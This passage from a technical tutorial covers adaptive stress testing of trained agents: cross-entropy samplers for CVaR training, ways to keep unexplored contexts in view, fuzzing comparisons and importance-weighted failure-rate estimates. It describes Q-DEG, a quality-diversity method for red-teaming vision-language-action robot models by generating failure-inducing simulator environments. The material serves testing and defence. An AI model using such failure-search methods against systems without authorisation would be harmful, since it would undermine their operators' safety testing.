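For numerical stability, Greenberg and colleagues clipped the weights in their experiments, limiting them to the range from 1/5 to 5. Clipping is common because one very large weight can dominate a batch, but in the maze it removes the fixed point.

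Clipping doesn't change the first two refits, because every weight in the second round is exactly 0.2. In the third round, the correct weight is 0.213 for a payment of 44.4, 0.078 for a payment of 100 and 0.013 for a payment of 200. Clipping raises the weight to 0.2 for every payment above 47.9, so an episode with a payment of 200 counts about 16 times as much as it should. Because the weights are now nearly equal, they correct almost nothing, and the refit gives a mean payment of about 120 instead of 76.4. Drawing a fifth of the batch from the nominal distribution, as the paper does, would lower the mean only to about 116.

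The mean is about 163 and then 202 in the next two rounds, and it eventually settles near 450, 14 times the nominal value. At that point 91% of draws fall in the tail, but too few of them are ordinary bad episodes. Payments between 44.4 and 100 make up 82% of the nominal tail but only 11% of draws from the clipped sampler, compared with 29% from the correctly fitted one. A tester who only counted bad episodes would miss this and think the sampler had improved.

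The lower limit on the weights causes the damage. A tester can drop it for the refit, since an episode with a small weight can't dominate the fit, and keep the upper limit, which prevents any single episode from dominating. The upper limit also introduces some bias whenever it applies.

Clipping makes the method more like the version used for optimisation, its other common use. De Boer and colleagues point out that the two versions are almost the same, and that the main difference is that the optimisation version has no weights. That version also has no nominal threshold. In the maze, with β = 0.2, it would multiply the mean payment by 2.6 every round, indefinitely. On a problem with a best answer, it converges on that answer, which makes it useful for finding a single worst context but not for representing a tail.

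In most current work, "the cross-entropy method" refers to the optimiser. For instance, De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) use a version of it in *Follow the Winners* to train agents built on language models. Their program repeatedly compares small groups of past runs, keeps the best of each group and adjusts the policy towards them. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agents did as well as those trained with two standard methods. The program refits only the agent's policy, not the environment settings.

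### CeSoR: the sampler as a training aid

Greenberg and colleagues built their sampler to fix an existing method for training cautious agents. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) had shown how to use sampled episodes to estimate the direction in which to change a policy to improve its CVaR, and had used this to train an agent to play Tetris. The method, later known as GCVaR, learns only from the worst fraction α of episodes in each batch.

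GCVaR fails in the Guarded Maze because of what Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. During training, up to half of the episodes in a batch took the safe long path, but none were among the worst 5%, so GCVaR never trained the agent on them. The agent learned to avoid the guard but also stopped trying to reach the target.

The paper's own method, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), adds the cross-entropy sampler and a training schedule to GCVaR. The agent learns from all episodes at first, and the schedule gradually narrows these to the worst fraction α, which it reaches after 80% of training. The schedule lets the agent see good strategies while the sampler keeps the conditions bad. In the main experiments, each training step used 400 episodes, with β = 0.2 and usually a fifth of the contexts drawn from the nominal distribution. The test results in the maze were as follows.

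| Training method | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| For average return | 4 | −63 |
| GCVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The −63 is consistent with the first section's hand calculation, which put the short path below −60. CeSoR loses two points of mean return but removes almost all of the risk.

The maze ablation tested the sampler and the schedule separately. The agent failed in the same way as under GCVaR when it had only the sampler, and it took the short path when it had only the schedule. The sampler was therefore necessary but not sufficient, and its contribution to the −7 cannot be measured separately.

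In the driving benchmark, where α was 0.01, the sampler drew more turns and emergency braking by the lead car. The resulting agent followed at a greater distance, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the rare collisions that the agent trained for average return had. The 28% lower cost in the worst 1% of episodes comes from this experiment.

In a third benchmark, a program rents computer servers as user requests arrive, and demand peaks suddenly about once in 72 episodes. CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 44% lower than that of a program trained for average return and 17% lower than GCVaR's. The sampler worked less well here because its family of distributions could not make one peak likely without also producing episodes with several peaks.

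For a tester, the paper's separate checks of the sampler are more relevant.

### Checks on the sampler alone

In the cleanest check of the sampler, which uses no agent, the context is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the return is that same number. The worst 10% of contexts are therefore the numbers below 0.1, whose mean is 0.05. Greenberg and colleagues used a Beta distribution, a family on the interval from 0 to 1, with one adjustable parameter that sets its mean. With 1,000 draws per round and β = 0.5, the mean of the samples reached about 0.05 within two rounds and stayed there.

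This shows that the method moves quickly to the right region, but comparing means is a weak test of fit. The real tail is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. A Beta distribution from this family with mean 0.05 puts 86% of its draws below 0.1, but half of its draws lie below 0.0004, where the tail has only 0.4% of its probability. This mismatch comes partly from a shortcut in the update, which set the new mean to the mean of the selected samples. The shortcut is exact for the exponential payment and the guard in the maze, but not for a Beta distribution. Minimising the divergence properly would give a mean of about 0.17, with 56% of draws below 0.1. A tester who uses a Beta sampler should therefore maximise the weighted log-likelihood numerically, which takes negligible computing time.

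The second check uses the training runs. In the driving benchmark, the mean return of the sampled episodes stayed reasonably close to the CVaR of nominal episodes for most of training, even though both kept changing. The same comparison applies to testing, because a sampler aimed at the worst 1% of episodes should produce a mean return close to the mean of that 1%. As the Beta example shows, this match is necessary but not sufficient.

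The third check varied β from 0.05 to 0.3. This made little difference in the maze and in driving. In the server benchmark, the sampler failed at β = 0.3, and its episodes remained about as good as nominal ones. Peaks occur in fewer than 2% of nominal episodes, so the worst 30% of a batch consists largely of uneventful hours, and fitting the sampler to those hours does little to make peaks more frequent. Kroese and colleagues give a similar theoretical condition, that the method is certain to reach its target only if the selected fraction is small enough. A tester who sees no change after several rounds should lower β before concluding that there is nothing to find.

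### RoML: the sampler over tasks

A year later, Greenberg and colleagues applied the sampler to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent adapts to each new task over a few episodes. Their method, RoML (Robust Meta RL), aims to improve returns on the worst fraction α of tasks ranked by mean return, the target described in the last section. It changes only how an existing algorithm chooses its training tasks.

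Unlike CeSoR, RoML has no schedule and trains the agent on every task in the batch. It also uses importance weights to estimate the nominal threshold from the entire batch, whereas CeSoR used only the nominal draws.

A third difference is that RoML ranks tasks instead of episodes, but this difference is smaller than it looks because RoML runs each task only once per batch, for two episodes in most of the experiments. The program therefore selects tasks by one noisy result each. A task with a good mean can be selected after a single bad run, just as it could if the target were the worst episodes.

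The main experiments used simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with tasks that differed in target speed or position, in mass, or in several physical properties at once. With α = 0.05, RoML improved the CVaR over tasks in all 18 comparisons with the algorithms it was built on. The gains varied widely. For a running cheetah with varying mass, the CVaR rose from 1,072 to 1,259, while for a four-legged walker with varying body properties, it rose from 1,365 to 1,368. In three of the 18 comparisons, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation across the 30 repetitions. The mean return over all tasks rose in five comparisons.

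A version without the sampler trained on the worst 5% of tasks in ordinary batches. It failed to learn in any of the cheetah environments, reaching a CVaR of 38 where RoML reached 1,259. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that discarding 95% of every batch left too little data to learn from. A cruder sampler, which kept replaying bad tasks from early in training, also did worse than RoML.

After a test, the sampler's fitted parameters also serve as a rough guide to which settings make the agent perform badly. In a small experiment outside reinforcement learning, a model had to learn sine curves that varied in height, frequency and phase. Using only the model's scores, the sampler shifted strongly towards tall curves and slightly towards high frequencies, but did not shift in phase.

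### Why the sampler returns to nominal

In the maze, CeSoR's sampler first drew guards that imposed large penalties. It went back to the nominal distribution after the agent had learned to take the long path, where it never meets the guard.

The fitting rule explains this. Once the agent avoids the guard, its return no longer depends on the context, so the contexts of the worst episodes have the same distribution as all nominal contexts. The weighted average over them is

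$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathbf{1}[R \le r]\;c\big]}{\mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathbf{1}[R \le r]\big]} = \mathbb{E}_p[c]$$

and the best-fitting sampler is the nominal distribution itself.

Greenberg and colleagues attribute the sampler's return to its nominal value to the contexts they kept drawing from the nominal distribution. Those draws are necessary if the guard probability has reached exactly 1, because the sampler then never produces an unguarded episode to weight. Otherwise, the weights are enough. The RoML experiments include a similar maze with a slippery bridge, where the sampler controls the mean of exponentially distributed rainfall. That sampler also returned to its nominal value after the agent had learned to avoid the bridge, even though no part of the batch came from the nominal distribution.

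If the sampler stays at or returns to nominal during a test, the controlled settings may not affect the agent's worst episodes, or the method may have failed, as it did with the servers at β = 0.3. Plotting returns against each setting helps distinguish the two cases, provided the batches contain enough of the rare settings to show an effect.

### Using it on a fixed agent

For an agent that has finished training, the tester keeps the five steps but drops the policy update, along with the schedule that protected the agent from blindness to success.

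With a fixed agent, the threshold $r_\alpha$ is also fixed, so the tester can estimate it from the nominal episodes of all rounds together. CeSoR has to estimate it again at each training step. In driving, it did so from the 80 nominal episodes in a batch, and the worst 1% of 80 episodes is less than one episode. The tester can also reuse old batches for the refit, as long as each episode keeps the weight computed for the sampler that produced it.

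The theory also fits a fixed agent better than one that is still learning. De Boer and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the method reaches its target level after a finite number of rounds and gives a consistent estimate of the best parameters within the chosen family. The proof assumes that the problem does not change over time. A fixed agent meets this assumption exactly, but Greenberg and colleagues can rely on the proof only if their agent learns much more slowly than the sampler.

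A tester with a fixed threshold for failure, such as a return below −50, can use it in place of $r_\alpha$. This is the original form of the method, and its target is the failure distribution. The return then has to be finer than pass or fail, because if the first batch contains no failures and all successes have the same score, there is no worst fifth to select and the sampler does not change. A miss distance, like the one in adaptive stress testing, lets the program rank the successes.

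Fitting can stop once the batch quantile has passed the target level and the parameters have settled. Kroese and colleagues suggest using much smaller batches for fitting than for the final estimate, for example 1,000 draws per round compared with 100,000. The fitting rounds can also yield more of the worst episodes than nominal sampling would. If two batches of 400 in the maze followed the path calculated above, they would contain about 120 episodes from the worst 5%, compared with 40 in 800 nominal episodes. Each batch from the third onwards would add about 224.

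## Keeping the rest of the context space in view

In the Guarded Maze, the fitted sampler puts 56% of its draws in the worst 5% of episodes, and every context it draws has a guard. Suppose the short path also had a trapdoor that deducted 100 points from the agent's score, and that it were open in one nominal episode in 1,000, only when there was no guard. The first batch of 400 would have about a one-in-three chance of including an open trapdoor. If it didn't, the sampler would never draw one, however long the test ran.

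The more episodes a tester runs on known failures, the fewer are left for finding unknown ones. The table shows this trade-off for 10,000 further episodes in the maze, split between the nominal distribution and the fitted sampler.

| Share of nominal draws | Episodes in the known 5% tail | Chance of never meeting the trapdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,590 | 100% |
| 5% | 5,340 | 61% |
| 20% | 4,580 | 14% |
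| 50% | 3,050 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 500 | 0.005% |

Nominal draws are most worthwhile at first. Moving a fifth of the budget to them loses 18% of the known bad episodes and cuts the chance of missing the trapdoor from 100% to 14%. Going from a fifth to a half loses another third of the known bad episodes and lowers that chance by only 13 more percentage points. The known episodes also become less useful as they accumulate. They make the estimate of the risk from guards more precise, but after a few hundred large payments, an engineer learns nothing new about the agent from one more.

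A tester can keep some draws nominal, penalise the sampler for concentrating, or reward it for finding failures unlike those it already has.

### A sampler that stopped looking

An ablation of RoML shows what can happen without any of these. Greenberg and colleagues replaced RoML's sampler with a naive adversary that drew the first 100 training tasks from the nominal distribution, stored the five with the lowest returns, and picked at random from those five for the rest of training. The table gives the resulting CVaR over the worst 5% of test tasks for a simulated cheetah. In one environment, three body properties vary between tasks. In each of the other three, a different set of ten physical properties varies.

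| Environment | No sampler | Five stored tasks | RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three properties | 835 | 839 | 935 |
| Ten properties, set a | 1,126 | 1,056 | 1,227 |
| Ten properties, set b | 1,536 | 1,340 | 1,697 |
| Ten properties, set c | 988 | 978 | 999 |

In two of the four environments, the naive adversary was clearly worse than no sampler, and in the other two it made almost no difference. Five points poorly represent the bad region in a ten-dimensional space. They also become outdated, because the adversary chose them when the cheetah could barely run, and tasks that were hard then may be easy later. The ablation can't show which problem did more harm.

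Only the first problem arises with a fixed agent, since its bad contexts stay bad. But a tester who stored the five worst of 100 contexts and kept rerunning them would learn nothing more about the other 95.

### Reference samples

The simplest remedy is to keep drawing part of every batch from the nominal distribution. CeSoR usually draws 20% of its contexts this way (80 in a batch of 400), and Greenberg and colleagues mention 50% in some runs. RoML draws none by default, but all its experiments with simulated bodies used 20%. The ablation therefore removed the reference samples along with the cross-entropy fit, so the difference between RoML and the naive adversary is the combined effect of removing both.

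How much do 80 reference episodes reveal? If a second failure region has nominal probability $p$ and the sampler never reaches it, the chance that $n$ reference episodes all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a region like the trapdoor, with $p$ = 0.001, this is 92% after one batch, 45% after ten and 2% after fifty. (These are batches drawn after the sampler has moved away. In the first batch, the sampler is still nominal and all 400 draws count.)

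The figures are for reaching the region, and an agent that gets there may still succeed. If it fails there half the time, the chance of seeing no failure after fifty batches is 14%. Fifty batches have a 96% chance of missing a region with a nominal probability of 1 in 100,000. Reference samples are ordinary testing on a fifth of the budget, so they share its weakness with very rare events.

One hit can be enough to redirect the sampler. Suppose the sampler has settled exactly on a known tail with nominal probability 0.05. Each of its 320 draws then has a weight of 0.05, while each reference draw has a weight of 1. The known tail contributes 16 from the sampler's draws and about 4 from the reference draws, or 20 in total. An open trapdoor adds 1. If the family of distributions can give the trapdoor its own probability, the refit assigns it 1/21, or 5%, and about 15 episodes of the next batch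 will have one. That is more than its proper share, but the new episodes have small weights, so the next refit lowers it to about 2%, which is correct for a region one-fiftieth as common as the known tail. The sampler then continues to draw about six per batch. (The next section explains how to weight the two kinds of draws as a single mixture.)

An agent in training and a fixed agent need reference samples for different reasons. The contexts where an agent does badly change as it learns. It may learn to handle guards and then start to fail in contexts the sampler no longer visits, so Greenberg and colleagues use reference samples to keep the whole context space in the data at every step. They also found that these samples made the estimate of the threshold $r_\alpha$ more stable.

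A fixed agent fails in the same regions throughout testing, so the only reason to look elsewhere is that the search may have missed a region at the beginning. The tester can therefore pool the reference episodes from all batches. After fifty batches there are 4,000 of them. If none showed a failure outside the known regions, the rate of such failures is below 3/4,000, or 0.00075, with 95% confidence.

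This sum isn't valid during training. If the policy changes enough in ten steps to make old results obsolete, only the last 800 reference episodes are evidence about the current agent, and the chance that they all missed the trapdoor is still 45%, no matter how long training has run. For a fixed agent, the share of reference samples doesn't have to stay constant. The chance of missing the trapdoor depends only on their total number, but it is better to run most of them early so that the sampler can learn from what they find.

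### Penalties for concentrating

Reference samples are separate from the sampler, which remains as narrow as before. A penalty changes the sampler itself. Let $s(c)$ be a score for how badly the agent does in a context, such as its estimated failure probability. With a KL penalty towards the nominal distribution, the program looks for

$$\max_q \;\; \mathbb{E}_q[s(c)] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

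where the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from $p$. The solution is $q(c) \propto p(c)\,e^{s(c)/\lambda}$. This is the exponential tilt from the discussion of targets, with $\eta = 1/\lambda$.

An entropy bonus uses no nominal distribution. Entropy, $H(q) = -\sum_c q(c)\log q(c)$, measures how evenly a distribution is spread, and the objective becomes

$$\max_q \;\; \mathbb{E}_q[s(c)] \;+\; \lambda\, H(q)$$

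with the solution $q(c) \propto e^{s(c)/\lambda}$. The table applies both to the delivery robot, with its failure probability on each surface as the score. Each entry gives the shares of dry, wet and icy tests.

| λ | KL penalty (dry / wet / icy) | Entropy bonus (dry / wet / icy) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards infinity | 90 / 9 / 1 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| 1 | 89 / 10 / 2 | 27 / 29 / 44 |
| 0.2 | 78 / 12 / 10 | 7 / 11 / 82 |
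| 0.1 | 37 / 9 / 54 | 1 / 2 / 97 |
| Towards zero | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

When λ is near zero, neither term has any effect and every test takes place on ice, the worst context. When λ is very large, the scores stop mattering, so the KL penalty returns the distribution to the nominal one, while the entropy bonus makes it uniform.

One useful way to choose λ is to calculate how often the sampler would visit a failure region that nobody has found yet. That region's score is zero because no test has failed there, so under the KL penalty its probability is its nominal probability divided by the distribution's normalising sum. For the robot at λ = 0.2, that sum is 1.22, so the sampler visits the region 82% as often as nominal testing would. This falls to 37% at λ = 0.1 and to less than half a percent at λ = 0.05. The penalty never excludes a context entirely, but a small reduction in λ can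 nearly do so. With reference samples, the tester sets the minimum sampling rate directly. The right λ also depends on the units of the score. A value that suits failure probabilities between 0 and 1 would be far too small for returns that range over 100 points.

With an entropy bonus, how often the sampler visits an undiscovered region depends on the region's size, not on how common it is in use. This helps if the region is large but rare. But size depends on how the tester describes the settings. Some of RoML's experiments multiplied the body's mass by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Greenberg and colleagues made the logarithm of this factor uniform, so half of the bodies were lighter than normal. If the factor itself were uniform, only a third would be. A tester who uses an entropy bonus has to choose between these two uniform distributions. In the maze, the payment has no upper limit, so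 no uniform distribution over payments exists. The KL penalty has neither problem because it compares the sampler with the nominal distribution, whatever the units. Flows, the neural samplers described later, are still often trained with entropy terms.

The KL divergence in CeSoR's fitting rule pulls the sampler towards the tail and does nothing to keep it near nominal. One could add a second divergence that does:

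$$\min_\phi \;\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\alpha\,\|\,q_\phi) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\phi)$$

Only the terms in $\log q_\phi$ depend on the sampler. Collecting them shows that this is the same as fitting the sampler to a mixture of the tail and the nominal distribution, in the proportions 1 to λ. With λ = 0.25, one-fifth of the mixture comes from the nominal distribution. In the maze, the fitted guard probability would then be 0.84 instead of 1, and the mean payment would be 67.5 instead of 76.4. About 44% of draws would fall in the tail, compared with 46% for the original sampler with 20% reference samples. In both cases, 16% of the contexts would have no guard.

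Because the two methods differ so little, reference samples are the better choice for most tests. They need no tuning and give the tester a plain count of nominal episodes. A penalty is more useful when the sampler is a large neural network, which can collapse onto a few contexts from one batch to the next.

### An archive of different failures

Nominal draws and penalties both spread the tests without using the results of earlier ones. A tester can instead store the failures and give the search credit for a new one only if it differs from those already stored. Corso, Du and colleagues did a simple version of this by making the bonus in adaptive stress testing grow with the distance from earlier failures. Quality-diversity methods do it more systematically by dividing some description of the outcomes into cells and keeping the best example for each cell. In testing, the best example is the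 context with the highest failure rate.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The method, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction fixed and varies 25 numbers in a simulator that set the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the lamp, and the colours of the background and of reflected light.

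The search starts from a Gaussian distribution around the default settings and draws eight environments at a time. Some of these don't match the robot's instruction, so a separate program moves the objects by the smallest distance that makes them match. For example, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the two are far apart, the program moves them closer together. Each repair reduces the search's reward, so it learns to propose environments that don't need one.

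The model then attempts the task four times in each environment, and the environment's score is the share of attempts that fail, except that four failures score zero. Zhao and colleagues wanted at least one success per environment because they later trained the model on its own successes. If the true failure probability is $f$, the expected score is $f - f^4$, which is highest at about $f$ = 0.63. An environment where the model fails 90% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of scoring zero. Someone who is only testing the model would want to keep those environments, after checking that the task in them is possible.

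Q-DEG uses the model's internal representation of the scene to decide whether a failure is new. It records the activity in the model's last hidden layer at the start of each attempt, averages this over the four attempts, and compresses the result from a thousand or more numbers to two. These two numbers retain about half of the variation and determine the environment's cell in the archive, a 100 × 100 grid.

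Each cell has a threshold $t$ that starts at zero. With $\hat{f}$ for the environment's score, the reward to the search is $\hat{f} - t$, minus the cost of any repair, and the threshold then rises a tenth of the way towards the score if the score is higher:

$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1\,\max(\hat{f},\,t)$$

Suppose the search keeps finding environments with a score of 0.75 in the same cell. The first earns 0.75, the second 0.675, and the fifth only 0.49. An environment with a score of 0.5 in an empty cell now earns more, so the Gaussian starts to move toward that cell. If the threshold jumped straight to the best score, every later environment in the cell that did no better would earn zero or less. Scores often tie because each environment gets only four attempts, so the search would get very little guidance. If a whole batch earns nothing, the search restarts from the worst environment in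 a randomly chosen cell of the archive.

The comparison covered ten simulated pick-and-place tasks and three models, which succeeded on 96% to 98% of attempts under the default settings. Every method got 3,200 attempts, enough for 800 environments. For two of the models, a search that used the same Gaussian but rewarded only the failure rate found about as many environments with partial failure as Q-DEG did. It found fewer for π0.5, the most robust model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that varied environments give the search starting points for reaching unusual ones. Q-DEG's environments also varied more in appearance on all three models, as judged by a separate image-recognition network. Because that network played no part in the search, this is a fair check on variety of appearance, but two scenes can look different and cause the same mistake.

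Drawing the settings uniformly over their whole range did poorly by the same count. It produced no environments with partial failure for the weakest model, 29 for the next and 179 for π0.5, because the models failed every attempt in most environments. An entropy bonus with a large coefficient would push the learned distribution toward uniform and cause the same problem.

Fine-tuning the models on their successes from Q-DEG raised their average success rate over the default tasks and the held-out environments from all the methods. The rate rose from 52% to 56% for the weakest model, from 61% to 79% for the second and from 67% to 81% for π0.5. Fine-tuning on the failure-only search gave 46%, 65% and 79%. As with CeSoR and RoML, these results measure the effect of training. For a fixed model, the relevant finding is that Q-DEG covered more varied failures in the same number of attempts.

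The archive groups environments by the model's initial representation of them, so two failures that begin alike but go wrong differently share a cell, and the archive keeps only one. The search also does not use the nominal distribution, so a filled cell shows that a kind of failure exists but not how often it happens. To estimate that, a tester still has to sample from a distribution with known weights.

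### Many failures or many kinds of failure

Q-DEG's main rival was a stripped-down version of itself. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, published a broader comparison in July 2026. Fuzzing is the practice of feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs, often small alterations of earlier ones, to make it crash. They ran five fuzzing methods and random testing on trained agents:

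- MDPFuzz alters earlier inputs quickly and with little computation.
- CureFuzz favours inputs whose outcomes a neural network predicts badly, as a sign of novelty.
- G-Model generates inputs with a diffusion model, the kind of network that also produces images.
- SeqDivFuzz stops an episode early if it resembles previous ones.
- QDFuzz keeps a quality-diversity archive, as Q-DEG does.

The agents had three tasks. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the methods varied only the starting position. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, they varied 15 numbers. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they varied 63 numbers that set the route, the weather and the other vehicles. The agents failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random configurations, respectively. Each method had 12 hours per task and five repetitions. A crash counted only if a second,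 independently trained agent completed the task in the same configuration, which excludes most configurations where the task is impossible.

Kang and colleagues measured effectiveness by the number of unique crashes. Crashes were distinct if they differed in starting configuration or trajectory, so two nearly identical falls counted as two. To measure diversity, they grouped similar crashes, once by input and once by the agent's behaviour, and counted the groups each time.

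| Method | MountainCar: crashes | BipedalWalker: crashes | BipedalWalker: input / behaviour groups | CARLA: crashes | CARLA: input / behaviour groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 157 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 291 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 140 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 188 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
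| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 77 | 10.0 / 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 195 | 4.0 / 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but it didn't win on diversity. In CARLA, its 291 crashes fell into only two groups of behaviour, the fewest of any method, while random testing found about half as many crashes in six groups. No other method led on diversity throughout. (MountainCar is too simple to tell them apart, with two behaviour groups for every method.)

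Much of the difference in crash counts comes from speed. In BipedalWalker, random testing ran about 445,000 tests in 12 hours, while SeqDivFuzz, which spends most of its time comparing episodes, ran 7,400. QDFuzz had the highest crash rate per test, at 5.6%, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. When the simulator is slow, this rate is a better guide than the crash count. In CARLA, where the simulator takes most of the time, all methods ran about 2,000 tests, and MDPFuzz had the highest crash rate, at 15%, compared with 9% for QDFuzz and 7% for random testing.

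The diversity scores are less reliable than the crash counts. Many are exactly 2, which may be the minimum, since the usual criterion for choosing the number of groups needs at least two. SeqDivFuzz's score of 8.0 in BipedalWalker has a standard deviation of about 6 over five repetitions. In Kang and colleagues' statistical comparison across the tasks, the methods did not differ significantly in input diversity. In behavioural diversity, SeqDivFuzz was below the top group of random testing, G-Model and QDFuzz, although Kang and colleagues single it out for finding diverse crashes.

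Random testing, which learns nothing, came second on crashes in two of the three tasks and was in the top group for varied behaviour. This supports keeping some nominal draws in every test, although the benchmark's random testing drew configurations from a generic range, not from a distribution estimated for real use. The crashes that different methods found also began from almost entirely different initial configurations, so a tester with time for two methods would probably learn more from combining them than from running the better one for longer.

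The most direct evidence for watching the rest of the context space is that repairing an agent can make it fail in new places. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the walking agent on the crashes each method found, then ran all the methods again. When the agent was fine-tuned on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz 31% more. On 1,000 random configurations, the failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, and most of the repaired agent's failures were in configurations the original agent had handled. Because a repair changes the agent, the tester has to restart the count of reference episodes from zero.

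## Estimating failure rates from a skewed sample

The sampler fitted to the Guarded Maze always draws a guard, with a mean payment of 76.4. If any payment above 44.4 counts as a failure, an agent on the short path fails in about 224 of 400 mazes from this sampler, or 56%. That percentage depends on the sampler as much as on the agent. The same agent fails in 91% of mazes from the sampler with clipped weights, whose mean payment drifted to about 450. Under the nominal distribution the agent fails in 5% of mazes, and the tester has to estimate that rate from a skewed sample.

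### The weighted estimator and its error

Let $y_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of the nominal failure rate $\mu$ adds up the importance weights of the failures and divides by the number of all episodes:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i$$

A maze from this sampler with payment $x$ has weight $0.477\,e^{-0.0182x}$, which is 0.21 at a payment of 44.4 and 0.08 at 100. The 224 failures have an average weight of 0.089, so their weights add up to about 20, and the estimated failure rate is 20/400, or 0.05.

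A single test will miss this value by some amount. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^2 y\big] - \mu^2\right)$$

In the maze, the expectation is 0.00675, which gives a standard error of 0.0033 for 400 episodes. For nominal draws, all weights are 1 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/400}$, or 0.011. The sampler therefore cuts the variance 11-fold, and ordinary testing would need about 4,500 episodes to reach the same standard error. The weighted test needs only 1,200, including two fitting rounds of 400 episodes each.

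A tester who doesn't know $\mu$ estimates the standard error from the spread of the values $w_i y_i$ in the batch, as Lipkis and Agogino do. Another useful number is the effective sample size. Applied to the failures, it is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2\,y_i}$$

which is the number of equally weighted failures that would give the same precision. The 224 weighted failures are worth about 148, whereas 400 nominal episodes contain only 20. The relative standard error is approximately $\sqrt{1/n_{\mathrm{eff}} - 1/n}$, or 6.5% here. If one failure has most of the total weight, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ falls to almost 1, however many failures the batch contains.

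The failure distribution is the ideal sampler when the draw determines the outcome, as it does here. *Adaptive Algorithms for Efficient Risk Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Kim, 2022) gives the standard proof. With this sampler, every episode would fail, every weight would be 0.05, and the variance would be zero. Nobody can build it without already knowing the failure rate, but it explains why a sampler fitted to the tail does well.

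### Failures the sampler never draws

The weights work only if the sampler can reach every context in which the agent might fail. The maze sampler doesn't meet this condition, but this has caused no problems so far because the agent fails only where there is a guard.

Suppose the trapdoor from the last section is much more common, open in 4% of nominal mazes, all of them unguarded, and that a fall through it counts as a failure. The true failure rate is then 9%, but the weighted estimate still averages 5%, with a standard error of 0.0033. The error is 12 times the standard error. Weighting cannot correct this because it only rescales sampled episodes. The standard error and the effective sample size are computed from the same episodes, so they don't reveal the problem either.

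The tester can check for missing coverage by averaging the weights of all episodes, successes included. The average is 1 if the sampler covers the whole nominal distribution. In the maze it is 0.2, so the sampler leaves out 80% of nominal mazes. Some testers divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. With this sampler, that would hide the gap and give an estimate of 25%, the failure rate among mazes with a guard.

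Giving the missing mazes a tiny probability makes the estimate correct on average, but it is almost useless in practice. If the sampler drew a guard with probability 0.999 instead of 1, each unguarded maze would have a weight of 800. About 98% of tests with 400 episodes would contain no open trapdoor and give an estimate near 5%. Most of the others would contain one, which would add 800/400, or 200 percentage points, and raise the estimate to about 205%. The average over all tests would be the correct 9%, but no single test would give an estimate close to that. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, also warn of estimates outside the range from 0 to 1.

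In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) measured the problem on a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright against random pushes. The pendulum falls, to the left or to the right, about twice in 100,000 runs. They fitted a sampler with a version of the cross-entropy method that used the same distribution of pushes at every time step. The sampler learned to push in only one direction, and its failure-rate estimates were 54% too low on average over ten trials of 50,000 runs. The spread between trials was just 5 percentage points, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

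Their own sampler uses a neural network to choose the distribution of pushes from the pendulum's current state, so it can push a left-leaning pendulum further left and a right-leaning one further right. Its estimates were 4% too low. On three other problems, with a pedestrian crossing and two kinds of aircraft, its average error was at most 6%, while the cross-entropy version's ranged from 22% too low to 63% too high. The reference value for the pendulum came from 10 million ordinary runs, which contain only about 200 falls and so give an error of about 7%. That could explain the 4% difference, but it is too small to explain the 54% one. A tester who sets only the context can't copy this sampler, because it chooses pushes during the episode.

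### Mixture weights

Reference samples can close the gap if the tester weights them correctly. Take a batch with 80 reference episodes and 320 from the sampler. The obvious method weights each episode by the distribution that produced it, so reference episodes get a weight of 1. The alternative treats the entire batch as one mixture with a nominal share ε:

$$w(c) = \frac{p(c)}{\varepsilon\,p(c) + (1-\varepsilon)\,q(c)}$$

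The denominator is at least $\varepsilon\,p(c)$, so no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. With a 20% nominal share, the limit is 5. An unguarded maze has exactly this weight, because only the nominal 20% of the batch can produce one. The table gives the average estimate and its standard error, in percentage points, for four tests of 400 episodes.

| Test | No trapdoor (true rate 5%) | Trapdoor in 4% of mazes (true rate 9%) |
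|---|---|---|
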